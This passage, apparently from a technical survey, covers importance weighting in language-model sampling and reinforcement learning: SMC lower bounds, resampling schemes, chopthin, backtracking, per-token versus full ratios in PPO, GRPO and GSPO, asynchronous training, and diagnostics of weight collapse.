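In the proof, the base model chooses among L tokens with equal probability at every step, and one secret opening of length 2T/3 is picked at random. The guide gives every text a score of 1 for the first 2T/3 steps. After that, the score rises by a factor of L per step for texts with the secret opening and falls by a factor of L per step for all others, so complete texts end with a weight of L^(T/3) or L^(−T/3).

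The secret opening has a base probability of L^(−2T/3), so all the texts that begin with it have a total weight of L^(−T/3), about the same as all other texts together. The target gives the texts with the secret opening just over half of the probability, so a sampler with an error of at most one third must return one of them more than one time in six. But the sampler can't identify the secret opening from the scores until it has tried that opening and continued past its end. It must therefore try at least one sixth of the L^(2T/3) openings, which is about 2 × 10^19 for L = 2 and T = 100.

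A small Bellman error ε makes the problem easier, but the bound has the same form, with 1 + ε in place of L. The same construction works if the base model chooses between two tokens with equal probability only once every log 2/log(1 + ε) steps, or about every 70 steps for ε = 0.01. The table gives (1 + ε)^(2T/3), and the sampler must again try at least one sixth of this number.

| Bellman error ε | T = 100 | T = 1,000 |
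|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.9 | 760 |
| 0.1 | 570 | 4 × 10^27 |

An error of 1% is harmless at 100 steps but requires at least 127 attempts at 1,000 steps. An error of 10% makes the 1,000-step problem infeasible. This is because the errors all have the same direction and multiply. At the end of the secret opening, the guide's score is 1, whereas the ideal score is (1 + ε)^(T/3). For ε = 0.1, the ideal score is 24 at T = 100 and 6 × 10^13 at T = 1,000. If ε is at most c/T, the product stays below a constant, so the upper bound for SMC in the previous section is polynomial.

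This is a worst case, and a guide with a 10% Bellman error can perform far better, as the earlier guide that overrates good endings did. The hidden branch is like a mathematical proof that depends on an odd first step whose value becomes clear only near the end.

### Limits with a good guide

If the guide stays within a constant factor of the ideal guide for every unfinished text, the computation required no longer grows exponentially. Golowich and colleagues prove that two smaller limits remain.

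Plain SMC can need order √T particles even with a perfect guide, as noted in the previous section. To see why, suppose the base model writes good and bad words equally often and each good word doubles the final weight, so that two thirds of the target's words are good. If A of the n particles have just added a good word, resampling picks one of them with probability 2A/(n + A). This probability rises more slowly as A grows, so a surplus of good words raises it by less than an equal deficit lowers it. The average probability is therefore about 2/3 − 0.15/n instead of 2/3.

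The same shortfall occurs at every step, so over T words it adds up to 0.15T/n good words. The number of good words in the target has a standard deviation of 0.47√T, so the particle count n must grow like √T to keep the error small. By the normal approximation, keeping the total variation error to 10% takes about 1.25√T particles, or 13 for 100 words and 125 for 10,000.

The other limit applies to every myopic method. Such a method chooses which texts of length t to keep without using the guide's scores for longer texts, and each text it keeps must extend one it kept a step earlier. It may use the score of every possible text of the current length, so the limit does not come from computing time. Golowich and colleagues let the guide be wrong by a factor of up to e³, about 20. They prove that no myopic method with log T/(4 log log T) particles works for all long texts, where T is the number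 of steps. On some problems, a set of outputs has at least half of the target's probability, but the method returns an output from that set less than T^(−1/5) of the time, which is about 6% for a million steps.

In the construction, the target favours a secret sequence of tokens, but the guide's score reflects each preference only one step after the sampler has had to choose, so a single particle must guess. Two particles could cover both options until the score reflects the preference. For larger batches, the construction therefore lengthens the delay and places within it a problem that is already too hard for a batch with one particle fewer. If the sampler splits its particles between the options, neither group is large enough for that problem, and if it commits to one option, it is often wrong. Repeating the pattern many times makes failure almost certain.

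In practice this rules out only tiny numbers of particles. The formula gives 1.3 for a million steps and does not reach 2 until T is about 2 × 10^11. The theorem matters because it shows that no fixed batch size is enough for every length, even with a guide that is never badly wrong. The known guarantees for SMC with an imperfect guide require n to grow at least in proportion to T, and nobody has closed the gap between that and log T.

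### One shared opening

Resampling also causes its own kind of collapse, which statisticians call path degeneracy, because a dropped text never returns. Traced backwards, the surviving particles' histories merge until they reach one common ancestor, and every particle has the same text up to that point. *Ancestry Tree Clustering for Particle Filter Diversity Maintenance* (2025) describes these histories as a tree, with a single trunk for the distant past and a crown of branches for recent history.

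A short calculation shows how far back the trunk ends. If the sampler draws parents independently in proportion to weight, two particles have the same parent with probability w_1² + … + w_n², which is 1/ESS. Two histories therefore take about ESS rounds to merge, and the whole batch takes about twice as many, provided that a particle's weight in one round doesn't predict its descendants' weights in the next. *Asymptotic genealogies of interacting particle systems* (2018) proves more generally that, for any fixed number of particles, the expected number of steps back to their common ancestor grows in proportion to n.

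*Path storage in the particle filter* (2013) bounds the expected distance for the whole batch by a quantity that depends on n but not on T, so longer texts share a larger fraction of their length. The same paper shows that the surviving histories contain at most about T plus a constant times n log n distinct steps, instead of nT. This saves memory only because the histories are mostly identical.

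In the earlier example, where a good word has weight 1.5 and a bad word 0.5, the ESS is 80% of n at every step. With 64 particles, the common ancestor is about 100 words back, so in a text of 2,000 words, all 64 share roughly the first 1,900.

The ESS does not detect this loss because it counts copies separately. Suppose four particles have weights of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. Their ESS is 1.06. Resampling resets it to 4, the maximum, although there is an 89% chance that all four particles are now copies of the same text. *Chopthin-Consensus Power Sampling* (Ahmadi, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) measures the loss by counting the original particles that still have descendants and the distinct texts in the final batch.

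A shared opening is a problem when the batch is meant to provide alternatives, as in a majority vote, or when early scores were wrong, since later scores cannot restore a lost opening. It does not by itself bias a sampler that returns one particle, because each new run can settle on a different opening. Never resampling would keep all n openings, but the weights would collapse.

Several remedies reduce the random losses of resampling: resampling less often, drawing more evenly, and using chopthin, a method that leaves the weights partly unequal. Unlike look-ahead and backtracking, these remedies add no information about how a text will end.

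### Resampling less often and more evenly

Independent draws are a wasteful way to resample because a particle that should get one copy on average often gets none or several. Systematic resampling lays the weights end to end along a line and picks n equally spaced points from a random start, so a particle that should get 1.5 copies on average gets either one or two. Stratified resampling picks one random point in each of n equal segments, which is almost as even. When all the weights are equal, systematic resampling keeps every particle exactly once.

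In the example with weights of 1.5 and 0.5, independent draws lose 41% of the particles in each round and systematic resampling loses 25%. The table gives estimates of how far back the common ancestor of 64 particles lies, based on the probability that two particles share a parent. Without resampling, the ESS falls to about 41% of n by the fourth word.

| Method | Words back to the common ancestor |
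|---|---|
| Independent draws after every word | 100 |
| Independent draws after every fourth word | 210 |
| Systematic resampling after every word | 250 |
| Systematic resampling after every fourth word | 310 |

Both changes add almost no computation, and together they triple the distance. But the distance does not grow with the length of the text, T, so all 64 samples in a batch still share the same opening after 2,000 words. Keeping several different openings requires a batch size that grows in proportion to T.

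### Chopthin

Ordinary resampling makes all the weights equal, which is stricter than necessary. Chopthin, which Gandy and Lau introduced in 2016, only requires the largest weight to be at most η times the smallest. It sets a threshold a and treats a particle of weight w as follows.

- If w is below a, the particle survives with probability w/a, and its weight rises to a.
- If w is between a and ηa/2, nothing changes.
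- If w is above ηa/2, the particle splits into about 2w/(ηa) copies, which share its weight equally.

The threshold makes the expected number of particles equal n. The expected total weight of each particle's descendants equals its old weight, so the target stays the same. For η = 5.83, the value Ahmadi and colleagues use, the ESS after resampling is at least about n/2 for large n and at least 13.2 for n = 32. In the example with one weight of 0.97 and three of 0.01, each light particle has an 11% chance of surviving, compared with 4% under systematic resampling.

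Ahmadi and colleagues tested chopthin in a version of Power-SMC with 32 particles and α = 2, on three models and five benchmarks. Compared with systematic resampling, chopthin raised the share of problems with at least one correct answer in the final batch in 13 of the 15 cases. The gain in variety was modest, and with Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, the final batch contained an average of 15.2 distinct texts instead of 13.0.

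This made little difference to a sampler that draws one particle with probability proportional to its weight. Accuracy rose in seven cases, fell in six and stayed the same in two. The benefit appeared when the researchers instead returned the answer given by the largest number of distinct texts. When both arms of the comparison used that vote, chopthin was more accurate in nine cases and less accurate in four.

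Chopthin and the vote together matched or beat standard Power-SMC in 14 of 15 cases. The largest gain, from 29.8% to 40.4%, was for Qwen3-4B on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. However, a single ordinary output from that model scored 39.9%, so most of this gain was recovering accuracy that standard Power-SMC had lost.

### Flatter weights and a look ahead

Early in a solution, process reward models often overestimate the chance that it will end up correct. Giannone, Xu and colleagues (2025) found this consistently in *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling* when they compared the scores of 1,000-token partial solutions with how often the finished solutions were correct. Resampling on such scores discards good solutions before they are far enough along to be recognized as good.

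Their method, entropic particle filtering, flattens the resampling weights early on. It divides the differences between scores by

(n/ESS) × (1 − t/T),

where t is the current step. If the ESS is a quarter of n at the start, differences shrink to a quarter of their size. The researchers use this rule only in the first half of the text and only when the ESS is at most n/2, so the divisor never drops below one. Flattening adds no information. It delays the decision until later scores, which are usually more reliable, can contribute. Unlike chopthin, it also changes how many copies a particle gets on average, so the sampler drifts from its original target unless it corrects the weights afterwards.

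An optional addition takes later text into account. Before resampling, the model extends each particle by one more step of up to 512 tokens. The sampler multiplies the particle's weight by the score of the extended text, then discards the extra step. The table gives percent accuracy on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, averaged over batches of 2 to 32 particles and five runs.

| Model and year | Best-of-n | Particle filter | Entropic | Entropic with look-ahead |
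|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, 2024 | 6.0 | 12.2 | 11.4 | 13.5 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 2025 | 15.8 | 16.4 | 18.4 | 19.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 2024 | 18.8 | 20.4 | 25.0 | 25.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 2025 | 18.4 | 18.6 | 20.8 | 23.0 |

Look-ahead helped every time, but only by 0.6 to 2.2 points, which is less than one of the 30 problems in a year's competition. It also requires an extra generation step per particle. Giannone and colleagues found that the advantage of their method shrinks as the number of particles grows, and they note that the method cannot compensate for a reward model that is consistently wrong. One step of look-ahead would probably not overcome the limit for myopic methods either, since a guide's information could arrive more than one step late.

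Flattening the scores is not always right. With the same process reward model on ten MATH500 problems, Golowich and colleagues often got higher accuracy by sharpening the scores, even though this moved the guide's distribution further from the target. They suspect that sharper scores remove wrong partial solutions more effectively. Solution length may explain the difference between AIME and MATH500, because AIME solutions take about ten times as many steps, which gives an early score more chance to prove wrong.

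### Backtracking

A sampler can also undo its choices. VGB, a method by Rohatgi and colleagues, keeps a single text and moves randomly by adding a token or deleting the last one. From an unfinished text, the probability of adding token v is proportional to p(v | text) × V(text + v), and the probability of deleting is proportional to V(text).

If the guide is ideal, the scores of the possible next texts average exactly V(text), so the sampler adds and deletes equally often. If the guide has overrated a text and its continuations score only a tenth as much on average, the sampler deletes 91% of the time and soon backs out of it, so later scores correct earlier ones. In the long run, VGB visits complete texts in proportion to p(y) × V(y), the target distribution. The guide's errors on unfinished texts slow the sampler but don't change this distribution.

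VGB moves back and forth at random, so it takes on the order of T² moves to cover T steps, even with an ideal guide. If the guide is wrong by a factor of up to K, the bound on the running time also grows like K⁴, so a factor of 2 multiplies the bound by 16. The moves must run one after another, whereas SMC extends all its particles in parallel and needs only T rounds.

Golowich and colleagues found that backtracking closely resembles SMC. They prove that a variant of SMC, in which each particle has a random number of children independent of the other particles, can visit exactly the same texts as VGB, including repeats. The variant explores all branches in parallel, while VGB explores them one at a time. In T² moves, VGB visits texts of each length about T times, and their guarantee for SMC also uses on the order of T particles. Backtracking therefore needs memory for only one text, but it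 does not reduce the total work.

The hidden-branch bound also applies to VGB. All the openings in that problem have equal scores, so VGB has to find the right one by trial and error, although it backtracks from the wrong ones once their scores begin to fall.

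## Importance weights in reinforcement learning on long outputs

Reinforcement learning also needs importance weights, although it changes the model instead of choosing among its outputs. In policy gradient, the usual method, the model generates a batch of outputs, and each update makes those with above-average reward more likely and the others less likely. Each output y contributes A(y) × ∇log π(y) to the update, where π is the current model. The advantage A(y) is roughly the reward of y minus the average reward for the same prompt, and ∇log π(y) is the direction of parameter change that increases the probability of y fastest.

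This contribution should be averaged over outputs of the current model. In practice, the outputs come from a slightly different model, the sampler, written μ. Generation is slow, so developers often split one batch into several parts and update the model after each, which means the later parts were generated by an older version of the model. In asynchronous training, some processors generate outputs while others update the model. This can make training two to three times as fast, but the sampler is then several updates behind the current model. Even with identical parameters, the inference engine (the software that generates the outputs) computes slightly different probabilities from the training software.

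The correction is to weight each output by

ρ(y) = π(y)/μ(y) = r_1 × r_2 × … × r_T,

where r_t is the ratio of the two models' probabilities for token t, given the text before it. The sampler now has the role of the base model, and the current model is the target. Li and Liu (2025) show in one line that the weighted average equals the true gradient.

Even if the reward model gives the whole output a single score, the log-weight log ρ is a sum over tokens, so its spread τ grows with length. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization*, measured this at three points while training Qwen3-4B and found that the standard deviation of the log-ratio over the first t tokens closely followed √t.

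### The variance of the full ratio

Suppose the chi-square divergence between the two models' next-token distributions is at most χ², whatever the text so far. The average of r_t² under the sampler is one plus this divergence, so it is at most 1 + χ². Averaging over the last token, then the one before it, and so on back to the start gives

E_μ[ρ²] ≤ (1 + χ²)^T.

Since ρ averages one, its variance is at most (1 + χ²)^T − 1. Zhang and colleagues show that this bound is exact if every token has the same divergence and the ratios at different positions are independent. The mean of ρ² is the coverage C, so ESS/n tends to 1/C for large n.

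For example, suppose the sampler chooses between two equally likely tokens at every step. If the current model gives them probabilities of 51.6% and 48.4%, χ² is 0.001. If it gives them 55% and 45%, χ² is 0.01.

| T | τ for χ² = 0.001 | C for χ² = 0.001 | ESS/n for χ² = 0.001 | C for χ² = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 90% | 2.7 |
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 2.7 | 37% | 21,000 |
| 10,000 | 3.2 | 22,000 | 0.005% | 1.6 × 10^43 |

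For outputs of 10,000 tokens with the smaller mismatch, the KL divergence is 5. The exp(KL) rule then requires about 150 outputs, and a low variance requires well over 22,000. Training runs typically draw 8 or 16 outputs per prompt.

### One ratio per token

PPO and GRPO avoid the product. They multiply each token's contribution to the gradient by its own ratio r_t, whose variance is at most χ² at any length. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, explain when this is justified. Write r_t = 1 + d_t. The full ratio is then

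1 + (d_1 + … + d_T) + products of two or more of the d_t.

Using one ratio per token keeps the sum and drops the products. This is accurate if the two models are very close, but it drops T(T − 1)/2 products of two terms, so the error can grow as T².

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, give a bound of this form. Let ε be the largest total variation distance between the two next-token distributions, and let rewards lie between 0 and 1. The improvement that the per-token method predicts then differs from the true improvement by at most

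2T(T − 1)ε².

For an output of T = 4,096 tokens and a KL divergence of at most 0.0001 per token, the bound is 1,677. The paper also proves bounds that grow as T^1.5 and as T. In this case, the first is 35, and the second is 8.2 if the divergence over the whole output is only 0.01. None of the three bounds guarantees anything, because no reward exceeds 1.

These are worst cases. Suppose an output has 1,000 steps, any mistake makes the output fail, and an update raises the accuracy of each step from 99.9% to 99.95%. The pass rate rises from 36.8% to 60.6%, a gain of 23.9 points. The per-token method predicts a gain of 18.4 points, so its error is 5.5 points, well below the 50 that the bound allows. The full ratio would work well here because C is only 1.28.

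### Clipping, truncation and length normalisation

PPO and GRPO also clip the ratios. Each token's term in the objective is

min(r_t A, clip(r_t, 1 − a, 1 + b) × A),

where clip moves any value outside the range to its nearest end. Once a token in a good output has become more than 1 + b times as likely, it no longer affects the update. Clipping thus discards the tokens that have changed most in the desired direction. It does not restrain large ratios in bad outputs. If the sampler gave a token a probability of 0.1% and the training software gives it 90%, the ratio is 900, and with a negative advantage it enters the update in full. (Li, Liu and colleagues describe this case but print the two probabilities the wrong way round.)

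Truncated importance sampling caps the full-output ratio ρ at c, giving each output the weight min(ρ, c). Since min(ρ, c)² is at most cρ, and ρ averages one, the average squared weight never exceeds c, however long the output. However, the cap introduces bias against outputs that are much more likely under the current model than under the one that sampled them. If log-weights are normally distributed, a cap of 8 removes 2% of the total weight at τ = 1 but 72% at τ = 3.2. *LlamaRL* (2025), a system for large-scale asynchronous training, caps each token's ratio instead, which leaves the bias from ignoring earlier tokens. Masking, a stricter variant, gives zero weight to outputs whose ratio exceeds the threshold.

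Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), which Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) developed for Alibaba's Qwen models, takes the T-th root of the full ratio,

s(y) = ρ(y)^(1/T),

and clips whole outputs instead of tokens. The root divides the log-weight spread by T, so the spread shrinks as 1/√T instead of growing as √T. But the result is no longer an importance weight for the current model.

Mohajer Hamidi, Behdin and colleagues (2026), in *Target-ESS Tempered Policy Optimization (TETPO)*, use the weights ρ^α, with α between 0 and 1. These are exact importance weights for a target proportional to π^α μ^(1−α), which lies between the sampler and the current model. At τ = 3.2, α = 1/4 raises ESS/n from 0.005% to about 54% in a large batch. For each prompt, they choose the largest α that keeps the ESS above a set fraction of the group. When the models are far apart, α falls, which keeps the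 ESS high but makes the weights correct less.

The table compares the weights of two 10,000-token outputs. One is 20 times as likely under the current model as under the sampler, and the other is one-twentieth as likely.

| Method | Weight | ρ = 20 | ρ = 1/20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ratio | ρ | 20 | 0.05 |
| Truncation at 8 | min(ρ, 8) | 8 | 0.05 |
| Masking above 8 | ρ, or 0 if ρ > 8 | 0 | 0.05 |
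| Tempering with α = 1/4 | ρ^(1/4) | 2.1 | 0.47 |
| GSPO, before clipping | ρ^(1/T) | 1.0003 | 0.9997 |

The GSPO weights are so close to one that they correct almost nothing, which suggests GSPO works mainly by filtering outputs. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) tested this on mathematics problems with Qwen3-30B-A3B. Learning curves with and without the weights mostly overlapped when clipping was kept.

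Zheng, Liu and colleagues clipped s(y) at 1 − 0.0003 and 1 + 0.0004. These limits correspond to full ratios of 0.74 and 1.49 for an output of 1,000 tokens, and 0.05 and 55 for an output of 10,000 tokens. GSPO discarded a share of tokens about a hundred times as large as GRPO did, yet it learned faster with the same amount of computation.

Zhang and colleagues propose multiplying the ratios only up to the current token, r_1 × … × r_t. Later tokens cannot change the probability of reaching position t, so including their ratios adds variance without removing bias. With χ² = 0.001, the variance at token 1,000 of a 10,000-token output is 1.7 instead of 22,000. This correction is exact if the advantage at each token depends only on the text so far. In their experiments, however, every token received the final reward, which also depends on later tokens that the sampler wrote, so the correction is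 not guaranteed to be exact.

They trained Qwen3-14B to solve competition problems with the help of Python code. Their method, which uses a clipping range that widens with √t on the log scale, averaged 58.8% accuracy on four benchmarks, compared with 55.5% for GSPO and 54.6% for GRPO. With a fixed range it averaged 55.7%, so nearly all of its advantage over GSPO came from the clipping rule. The fixed range clipped almost no early tokens but up to 20% of late ones.

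### Training with an outdated sampler

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, tracked the ESS of full-output weights while training Qwen2.5-7B on competition mathematics with a sampler up to ten updates behind the current model. They truncated the ratios at 8, which had delayed failure longest among the clipping and masking methods they tried. The ESS declined and then collapsed. After that, the KL divergence between the sampler and the current model jumped, and reward and accuracy fell sharply. Runs on school mathematics and arithmetic puzzles failed in the same way.

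Their remedy multiplies the learning rate by the square root of the current ESS/n divided by its value when the sampler is up to date. If ESS/n falls from 0.9 to 0.1, the learning rate drops to a third. They compute the ESS from the uncapped ratios, since the cap would hide the problem. They also replace the average reward in the advantage with the baseline that minimises the variance of the weighted gradient,

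b = Σ w_i² g_i² R_i / Σ w_i² g_i²,

where R_i is the reward of output i, w_i its weight and g_i the length of its gradient vector. The table compares the combined method with training that waits for fresh outputs.

| Task | Accuracy, fresh outputs | GPU hours | Accuracy, outdated sampler | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic puzzles, 10 updates behind | 38.4% | 143 | 41.9% | 90 |
| MATH-500, 10 updates behind | 72.0% | 134 | 71.6% | 93 |
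| AIME 2025 with tools, 2 updates behind | 26.7% | 420 | 27.8% | 169 |

Training remained stable with a sampler 128 updates behind the model being trained. Most of the alternatives, including truncation alone and GSPO, failed to prevent collapse in a test on school mathematics with a smaller model and a sampler 12 updates behind. One masking rule eventually discarded every output, leaving no data to train on.

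The experiments show that a falling ESS is an early warning of collapse, but they don't establish that high variance causes it. The ESS and the KL divergence depend on the same ratios, and a lower learning rate also keeps the current model closer to the sampler. *Beyond Precision* (2026) found that truncation and masking sometimes only postponed collapse, and recommends a learning-rate schedule instead.

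Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues tested tempered weights with a sampler 32 updates behind the model being trained. With tempering, Qwen3-Base-1.7B averaged 44.4% over five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 42.3% for M2PO (the best alternative), 39.0% for GSPO and 34.2% for GRPO. M2PO drops the tokens with the most extreme ratios, and its accuracy peaked early and then declined. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, tempering scored 18.5% and the best alternative 16.2%. The researchers have not worked out the bias from choosing α on the same small group of outputs.

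### When the two engines disagree

Zheng, Lin and colleagues split each token's importance ratio into two factors. One compares the training and inference engines at the same parameters, and the other compares the new parameters with the old. The engine factor remains even when the sampler is up to date.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Speed Kills Stability*, report four GRPO runs with Qwen3-14B-Base that learned normally at first and then collapsed. Each step used 1,024 outputs, 16 for each of 64 prompts. Some runs made only one update per batch, so outdated outputs could not explain the failure, and the researchers traced it to a mismatch between the training and inference engines. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compared training with and without this mismatch and found that small numerical disagreements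 alone can cause a collapse.

Mixture-of-experts models are especially vulnerable. For each token they use only a few of their many subnetworks, the experts, and a tiny rounding difference can change which ones. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the engine mismatch as a shift d in a token's log-odds, and found that d has a heavy upper tail in these models. If the inference engine gives a token probability p, the ratio is

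e^d / (1 − p + p e^d).

The paper caps d instead of the ratio. A cap of d = 1 allows a ratio of up to 2.7 for a token with a probability of 1%, but only 1.07 for one with a probability of 90%. On each of three mixture-of-experts models, this method had the highest average score across five benchmarks. Adding a limit on unusually low values of d reduced accuracy.

Another approach, Routing Replay, makes the training engine reuse the experts chosen during generation. This reduces the mismatch, but the model being trained then differs slightly from the deployed model, which chooses its own experts. Zheng, Lin and colleagues ran experiments totalling hundreds of thousands of GPU hours on a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. The basic policy gradient with per-token weights was the most stable method when they made one update per batch, but with several updates they needed both clipping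 and Routing Replay to keep training stable.

### Weighting preference pairs

DPO trains on a fixed set of answer pairs, each with a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l. Its loss is meant to keep the trained model π near the reference model p that it started from. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, show that this restraint matches a KL penalty only if the pairs come from the current model. As training moves π away from p, probability can drift to answers that the data never covered. They therefore multiply each pair's loss by

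min(π(y_w)/p(y_w) × π(y_l)/p(y_l), c).

The paper's formula uses max instead of min, but the published abstract describes a cap. Without the cap, the weighted loss is an unbiased estimate of the loss on fresh pairs. The weight is a product of two full ratios, so the exponent in the variance bound is the combined length of both answers.

The main experiment trained Llama-3.2-3B to summarise Reddit posts and used a separate reward model to measure true quality. With a weak KL penalty (β = 0.01), most other methods peaked after 30% to 40% of the first pass through the data and then got worse. Weighted DPO kept improving or levelled off, at a much lower KL divergence. The best cap, about 2.7, gave a win rate of roughly 92% against the dataset's preferred summaries.

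On a dialogue dataset, GPT-4 preferred weighted DPO's answers to those in the data 74.0% of the time, and ordinary DPO's 71.1% of the time. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general instruction following, weighted DPO scored 6.3%, ordinary DPO 5.8%, and a method with a chi-square penalty 6.9%.

Nguyen and colleagues describe the effect of the weights as a form of early stopping. The average ratio π/p fell during training, so more and more pairs had almost no weight, and the updates shrank before the model could move further away. The weights probably do not help by making the old pairs representative of the current model, because weighted DPO settled at a KL divergence of about 30 in the summarisation experiment, where the exp(KL) rule requires about 10^13 outputs.

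## Measuring collapse in language models

The earlier example with rare excellent answers showed that a low ESS is a reliable sign of collapse, but that the ESS can also be high when the batch misses much of the target. Estimates from such a batch can be badly wrong.

Suppose the base model answers a question in the usual way 999 times in 1,000, with rewards that average 0 and have a standard deviation of 0.5. Once in 1,000 times it uses a better approach, with rewards that average 8 and have the same standard deviation. At λ = 1, the better approach has 75% of the target's probability. The table shows typical results for batches of 200 outputs. About 82% of batches contain no outputs that use the better approach, and 16% contain exactly one.

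| | No better answer in the batch | One better answer in the batch | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESS | 156 | 1.2 | – |
| Largest weight | 2% | 93% | – |
| Target's average reward | 0.25 | 7.5 | 6.2 |
| log Z | 0.1 | 2.8 | 1.5 |

When the effective sample size (ESS) is 156, the usual standard error for the average reward is about 0.04, but the actual error is 6. Batches with an ESS of 1.2 give much more accurate estimates, so discarding batches with a low ESS would leave the worse ones.

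### Estimated variance

Chatterjee and Diaconis object to the common practice of judging importance sampling by its estimated variance. For a quantity f, this estimate is

v = (1/n²) × Σ f(y_i)² ρ(y_i)² − (batch average of fρ)²/n,

where ρ is again the ratio of target to base probability. They prove that for any tolerance ε there is a fixed sample size at which v falls below ε with probability at least 1 − 4ε. The same sample size works for every target, every base distribution and every f whose root mean square under the target is at most one. But the number of samples needed for an accurate estimate can be arbitrarily large, so a test based on v must sometimes report success far too early. For ε = 0.1, their limit on the fixed sample size is about 2 × 10^303, which makes the theorem an objection of principle rather than a practical prediction.

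The problem appears at realistic sizes in the earlier example with 100 coin flips, where the base coin is fair and the target coin lands heads 70% of the time. In a typical batch of 100 sequences, the luckiest has about 62 heads and a ρ of 4.3, and nearly all the others have a ρ close to zero. The average of ρ should be one, but the batch average is about 0.08, with an estimated standard deviation of only 0.05. Chatterjee and Diaconis simulated this case with up to a million sequences and found that the estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small throughout, even when the estimate was wrong.

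The ESS does better here because it depends on the relative sizes of the weights. For the same batch it is about 3 out of 100, which is a clear warning. Chatterjee and Diaconis think their theorem could extend to self-normalised diagnostics such as the ESS, but they have not proved it. They also expect problems with estimates of the KL divergence, because any diagnostic that is itself an importance sampling estimate fails when importance sampling does.

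### The average largest weight

Their alternative is q_n, the largest normalised weight in a batch of n, averaged over many batches. It is also the probability that soft best-of-n returns the same output as best-of-n. Because q_n always lies between 0 and 1, repeated batches can estimate it as precisely as needed. The unknown constant Z cancels when the weights are normalised. They suggest accepting n once q_n falls below a threshold such as 0.01.

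Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that, for every pair of distributions, a small q_n is necessary for accuracy, although their bound is too weak for practical use. In the coin example, with 500 batches at each sample size, q_n was stable and correctly showed that small samples were inadequate. In another test, on random paths that cross a 10 × 10 grid without revisiting a point, q_n was above 0.2 with 1,000 paths, began to fall noticeably near 10,000 and was tiny at 100,000.

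A small q_n is not always sufficient. One counterexample has N outcomes that are equally likely when sampled, but the target puts about half of its probability on one of them. If n is large but still far below N, almost every batch misses that outcome and has equal weights, so q_n is small.

In the example with the better approach, q_200 is about 0.17, well above the threshold, because some of the batches it averages over contain a better answer. But ten batches of 200 have only an 86% chance of including such a batch, the same chance that a single batch of 2,000 outputs has of containing a better answer. If the better approach appeared once in a million outputs, with an average reward of 15, it would still have about three quarters of the target's probability, but q_1000 would be only about 0.005. A batch would then pass the test even though it almost certainly contained no output that used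 the better approach.

### KL-based ESS and Pareto fits

Sanz-Alonso suggests a version of the ESS based on the KL divergence instead of the chi-square divergence. It is n divided by the exponential of the KL divergence from equal weights to the actual ones, which simplifies to

ESS_KL = exp(−Σ w_i log w_i).

ESS_KL also ranges from 1 to n, but a few very large weights lower it less than they lower the usual ESS. For the four outputs with rewards 0, 1, 2 and 3, ESS_KL is 2.58 at λ = 1 and 1.23 at λ = 3, compared with 2.09 and 1.10 for the usual ESS. If rewards are normally distributed, ESS_KL/n approaches exp(−τ²/2) as the batch grows, which is consistent with the exp(KL) rule, while ESS/n approaches exp(−τ²).

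Sanz-Alonso recommends ESS_KL, the effective sample size based on KL divergence, for targets whose chi-square divergence is infinite. For example, if the density of rewards falls as exp(−r) and samples are weighted by exp(λr) with λ = 0.5, the usual ESS/n tends to zero as n grows, roughly like 4/log n, even though a moderate batch gives good estimates of bounded quantities. ESS_KL/n tends to 74%.

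Another diagnostic fits a Pareto distribution to the largest weights, in which the probability of a weight exceeding w falls like w^(−1/k). The variance of the weights is finite only if k is below 1/2, and their mean only if k is below 1. A common rule of thumb is to distrust the results when the fitted k is above about 0.7. With exponentially distributed rewards, k equals λ.

With normal rewards, the true k is zero at any reward strength, because every moment of the weights is finite. But a finite batch shows only part of the tail. Near the largest of n weights, the tail resembles a Pareto distribution with k of about τ/√(2 log n), which is about 0.8 at n = 1,000 and τ = 3. This approximate k reaches one at the freezing threshold for soft best-of-n, so a high fitted k is a sign that λ is too large for the batch.

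Neither method can detect outputs that are missing from the batch. In the example with the better approach, when the batch has no better answer, ESS_KL is about 176 out of 200 and the largest weights have a light tail.

### Estimates of the normalising constant

SMC's estimate of Z provides a different check. The estimate is correct on average, but its logarithm is too low on average. Zhao and colleagues proved that this shortfall in log Z is at least the KL divergence from SMC's output distribution to the target, so a small shortfall guarantees accurate sampling.

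Golowich and colleagues list several drawbacks. The shortfall may be much larger than the divergence, so a large shortfall does not show that the divergence is large. The result applies only to SMC and cannot be used to compare SMC with other methods. Measuring the shortfall also requires the true log Z, or a good bound on it. Repeated runs cannot replace this, since most batches in the example above give estimates of log Z near 0.1 when the true value is 1.5.

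Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues show that, for the power distribution, an estimate of Z (the sum of p(y)^α over all outputs) can be far too low but is unlikely to be far too high. By Markov's inequality, the chance that the estimate exceeds Z/δ is at most δ, for any number of particles. Underestimates have no comparable limit, because the sampler can miss the outputs with most of the weight. If the estimate keeps rising as n grows, the smaller batches were probably too small.

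Their measurements show such a rise. They ran Power-SMC on MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and α = 4, and converted each estimate of Z into an entropy, (log Z)/(1 − α).

| Particles | Average entropy estimate | Implied average log Z |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 25.3 | −75.9 |
| 32 | 23.2 | −69.6 |
| 64 | 22.6 | −67.8 |

The average log Z rises by 8.1 from 8 to 64 particles, a factor of about 3,300 in Z. It still rises by 1.8 from 32 to 64, a factor of six, so even 64 particles may be too few for an accurate estimate.

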